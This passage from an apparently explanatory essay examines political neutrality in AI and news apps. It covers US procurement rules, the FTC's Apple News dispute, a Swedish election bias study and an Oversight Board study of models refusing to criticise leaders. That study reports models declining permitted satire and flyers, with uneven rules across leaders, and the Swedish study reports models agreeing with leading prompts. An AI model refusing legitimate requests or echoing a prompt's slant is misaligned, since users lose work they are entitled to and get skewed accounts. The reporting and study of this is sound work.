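Agencies have to ask sellers for an acceptable use policy, a technical summary of the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way to report biased answers. They can also ask for the model's standing instructions, the results of bias tests, and any changes the company made to comply with another government's regulations. Sellers have to meet the principles to qualify for the contract and be paid, and an agency can end the contract if a seller refuses to correct a violation. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. It doesn't cover the chatbots and browsers that members of the public choose.

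The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) contains a contract clause under which an AI system must not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default, whatever the developer intended. An accidental lean could therefore breach the clause even if it is acceptable under the order's rule on intentional bias. Contractors have to test for bias, correct it at their own expense and check again every year, and the department can withhold payment if they fail to correct it.

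### When truth and neutrality conflict

Truth-seeking and neutrality rarely conflict if neutrality only forbids manipulation. An accurate AI summary of a party's defeat in a vote doesn't manipulate anyone, even if the party dislikes it.

The two principles can conflict under the Department of Energy's clause, because it also forbids default answers that "disadvantage" any viewpoint. Suppose an official asks for a summary of a protest after which a website falsely reported that police had killed a man. A truthful summary would say that he is alive, which disadvantages the view that the police killed him. No sensible official would call that a breach, but the clause does not rank the two principles, and a contractor worried about its payment might prefer a summary that says accounts differ.

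Mixed questions are harder. If most of the evidence suggested that a wage law had eliminated few jobs, a truthful answer would help the law's supporters. The contractor could defend that answer by citing the studies and applying the same standard to evidence from either side. But saying that economists disagree would be safer commercially, even if few of them did. A clause that put truth first on factual questions would remove much of the temptation to give the safer answer.

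### Is the government neutral?

The best defence of these rules is that they cover the government's own tools, where the philosophical case for neutrality is strongest because people can't choose another tax office and pay for it whichever party they support. The government, like any customer, can also specify what it wants to buy, and Vought mostly asks companies to disclose how their models work instead of telling them which answers to give.

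The main criticism is that the government is a party to many of the disputes it wants the models to be neutral about. The order's title names one side's ideology as the problem. If a Democratic president had signed an order with identical principles called *Preventing Right-Wing AI in the Federal Government*, Republicans would reasonably expect officials to enforce it unevenly. The memo doesn't define "ideological dogmas", so officials have a lot of room to decide what counts.

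A company that wants federal contracts has a reason to avoid answers that federal officials would dislike. If it trains one model for all its customers, the public may get the same cautious answers.

The wording of the two principles is fairly neutral, but the order's title isn't. Enforcement would be better evidence of neutrality than the wording or the title. If agencies complained about right-wing slants as readily as left-wing ones, the rules would deserve much more trust.

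### The Apple News dispute

American officials have also questioned the balance of Apple News, an app that collects stories from many publishers and that Apple installs on its devices. The Media Research Center (MRC), a conservative watchdog, recorded the app's top stories each morning in January 2026. None of the 620 stories came from a right-leaning outlet, the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *Trump’s FTC chief says he’s not the ‘speech police’* (2026). 440 of them came from outlets that AllSides rates as left-leaning.

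In February Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), wrote to Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook. The FTC protects consumers from unfair and deceptive business practices. Ferguson conceded that it is "not the speech police" and can't require Apple to take political positions or balance its news, as MRC Free Speech America (2026) reported. But the Federal Trade Commission argued that a company which promotes or suppresses news because of its politics may break the law in any of three ways:

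- The practice contradicts the company's terms of service.
- Consumers reasonably expect something else, so the company deceives them by not disclosing its favouritism.
- The practice causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs.

Critics attacked both the count and the legal theory. AppleInsider, a website that covers Apple, objected that the MRC checked the app once each morning and could have missed Fox News stories that appeared in the evening. The MRC had also looked for stories from Breitbart and The Gateway Pundit, which don't publish on Apple News. AppleInsider added that right-leaning outlets sometimes appeared in the sections Apple's editors choose, even during that month.

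These are fair objections, but they probably don't explain a count of zero. If only 1% of the stories available to Apple's editors had come from right-leaning outlets, a random selection of 620 would have had about a 0.2% chance of including none. Editors don't pick at random, but the Daily Mail, the New York Post and Fox News all publish on the app. AllSides (2026) did its own count and reported that 54% of Apple's "Top Stories" came from the left and, again, none from the right.

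Both counts use AllSides' ratings, so they aren't fully independent. The MRC's "leftist" outlets include the Associated Press, which many readers would put in the centre. Moving it there would lower the figure of 440 but leave the number of right-leaning stories at zero. Neither count covers what the articles said, and AllSides notes that its analysis doesn't show whether the imbalance was intentional.

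Ferguson's legal theory looks weaker than the count. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the US Constitution protects Apple's choice of stories and that Apple never promised balance. In its terms, Apple offers the content "as-is" and tells dissatisfied readers to stop using it. Ferguson's letter didn't cite a specific term that Apple might have broken, as *Trump FTC wants Apple News to promote more Fox News and Breitbart stories* points out. The Cato writer who criticised the letter, and who used to work on content policy at Meta, still accepts that large platforms have historically favoured left-wing views.

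Senator Marsha Blackburn supported the FTC. In a letter to Cook, Blackburn (2026) stressed that the app comes with Apple's devices, which means many readers never chose it. Their lack of choice strengthens the ethical case for balance, but it doesn't mean that an unbalanced selection breaks a promise.

On 30 November 2026, MRC president David Bozell asked the FTC to investigate Apple News further (Cornelio, 2026, *MRC President David Bozell Urges FTC Chairman to Investigate Apple News*). Over 12 months, the MRC had counted 4,832 promoted stories from left-leaning outlets and 81 from right-leaning ones, a ratio of about 60 to 1. AppleInsider replied in *Right-wing think tank again wrongly wants Apple News punished for bias* (2026) that the MRC's own methods were creating the problem it complained about.

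AI plays only a small part in this dispute. Apple's editors select the top stories by hand, so the most striking figures reflect human choices. Apple News also has algorithmic feeds, and Blackburn asked Apple to explain how it divides the work between editors and algorithms, but nobody involved has shown that a language model caused the imbalance.

The FTC's theory could still matter a great deal for AI tools, since a chatbot that picks sources does much the same job as a news app. But because the FTC could enforce a public promise of objectivity, such as OpenAI's, companies would be safer promising nothing. Lawyers might then advise developers to stop publishing standards, which would leave readers worse informed. It would be better to require only that companies advertising neutrality publish the test they use.

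The FTC's choice of evidence raises the same doubt as the title of Trump's order. Tech Policy Press observes that the FTC may use the work of organisations researching media bias against another company, or may investigate the organisations themselves, depending on their findings.

### Six models in a Swedish election

Definitions written for American politics may not work elsewhere. Before Sweden's September 2026 election, *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 107 issues, most of them from popular online voting guides. The study combined each issue with 77 writing tasks, such as a speech or a policy brief, and worded every request in neutral, positive and negative terms. Across the six models, this made 148,302 requests, all in Swedish.

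Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled each text by whether it supported or opposed the proposal. The researchers turned its labels into a score from −2 (completely against) to +2 (completely for) and compared the models' scores with the positions of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties.

All six models came closest to the centre-left Social Democrats, but the differences between parties were too small to be statistically significant. Grok was almost equally close to the centre-right Moderates. Bruinsma says in Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) that the models often end up "somewhere towards the middle of the Swedish political ...".

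Grok differed from the other five on migration, crime and gender. On whether health and education staff should have to report undocumented migrants, it averaged +1.2, while the others averaged about zero. Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, links this to Elon Musk's stated wish for Grok to reflect his political views more closely. If Johansson is right, a voter in Sweden may get a different account of migration because of the beliefs of an American company's owner.

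The finding about the Social Democrats is weaker than it looks. The voting guides score each party −2, −1, +1 or +2 on an issue, but never 0. A model that always wrote balanced text would score 0, so it would be at least 1 point from every party on every issue. It would be closest to the party that answered "completely" (±2) least often, regardless of that party's positions. This matters most for OpenAI's model, which usually wrote balanced text on 77 of the 107 issues.

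The models also tended to agree with whatever the request proposed. Even the neutral requests could be leading, such as one for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro". On average, the five models other than Grok supported both introducing a third legal gender (+0.83) and repealing the Gender Recognition Act (+0.79), although these proposals are politically opposed. Much of what looks like a political position may therefore be a result of how the request was worded.

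An average can also hide variety. Grok's texts on the third legal gender averaged −0.46, but they included 11 that were entirely in favour, 20 that were entirely against and 25 that were balanced. A voter's answer would have depended on the kind of text they asked for. The researchers published before people had finished checking Gemini's labels.

Bruinsma and colleagues note that in a similar American test, all the models leaned toward the Democrats. They suggest that the political context explains the difference, because Sweden is generally further to the left. A model could give much the same answers in both countries and be centrist in Sweden but left-leaning in the United States. The issues also differed, so the comparison can't prove this explanation.

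Danish researchers studied several leading chatbots in February and March 2026 and concluded that the chatbots are biased and that people shouldn't use them for political advice, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026).

### Criticising kings and presidents

Some governments punish people for mocking their leaders, and models seem to have become somewhat cautious as a result. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) compared how ten models treated leaders and governments in five places that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). The Board is an independent body that reviews decisions by Meta, the owner of Facebook, and its researchers questioned the models in March 2026.

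When the researchers asked for a critical protest flyer or a satirical limerick, the models refused 14% of requests for the permissive places and 34% for the restrictive ones. The requests came from Australia, where Thai law doesn't apply, but Gemini 3 Pro still declined to criticise the King of Thailand and mentioned Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy. Other refusals cited a general policy against criticising named leaders, but the same model then produced flyers about Donald Trump or King Charles.

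The models applied different rules to different leaders, which is a clear failure of neutral procedure. The study doesn't show why. Developers may have restricted the models deliberately, or the models may have learned this caution from their training data. The test involved flyers and poems, so it doesn't show that models soften news about Thailand, but researchers should check whether they do.

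It is less clear that models should treat all these governments alike in every respect. When models gave an opinion, they were more likely to recommend supporting a government in a permissive place, often mentioning democratic values. This favours some governments over others, but it is defensible under the British principle that impartiality doesn't require detachment from democracy. Models were also more likely to advise against protesting in restrictive places, usually because of the legal risk or danger. Someone deciding whether to join a protest in Cambodia would want to know about that danger, which someone in Australia who wants a flyer doesn't face.

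The Oversight Board judged the models by international human rights law, which strongly protects political criticism. An advantage of this standard is that no single government or company wrote it, but it is a standard of free expression, not of balance. When the researchers demanded a yes or no about a leader and a model gave both sides instead, they counted the answer as a refusal, though Anthropic would probably have called it even-handed.

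### Who should set the standard?

Companies, governments, publishers and users all have some claim to decide what counts as balanced. A citizens' panel would also have some claim. Its members are chosen at random, hear evidence, question experts and agree on rules.

| Who decides | Best claim to authority | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | They build the tools and can correct them quickly | Nobody elected them, and an owner may have political aims |
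| Governments | Voters can remove them, and they can enforce rules | They are often a side in the dispute |
| Publishers | They know what their own articles meant | They compete with the other outlets in the summary |
| Users | They know what they want to find out | They can't see what a summary left out |
| Citizens' panels | They include people from different sides with no product to sell | They are slow, and somebody has to choose the evidence they hear |

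Publishers have a strong claim over summaries of their own work, but not over summaries that merge their reporting with a rival's. If a browser's summary misstates an article's argument, the publisher is entitled to a correction.

Users should be able to choose a summary's length, subject and even point of view, provided the default is balanced. Customisation can't replace a balanced default, because most readers will probably never change the settings.

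A citizens' panel is the most promising way to settle questions about values, such as which sides a summary of a rent dispute must include. The panel would have to be fairly large to reliably include members of small minorities. If a minority makes up 5% of the population, a random panel of 12 has a 54% chance of including none of its members, while a panel of 100 has less than a 1% chance. A panel could not review thousands of summaries a day, so it would have to write general rules and leave the company to apply them.

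The best arrangement would divide the work. A panel could decide the value questions, the company could turn the panel's answers into a published test, and independent researchers could run that test on the finished product. The government could punish companies that lied about the results, without deciding what counts as a balanced answer to a political question.

Each country would need its own panel, because the sides in a Swedish dispute differ from those in an American one. That would be expensive, but a company could start with its largest markets. Panels wouldn't work everywhere. In Thailand, a panel couldn't safely discuss how a chatbot should describe the king, and its members' silence wouldn't mean they consented. In a country like that, human rights law would be a better starting point than the local rules or a company's own.
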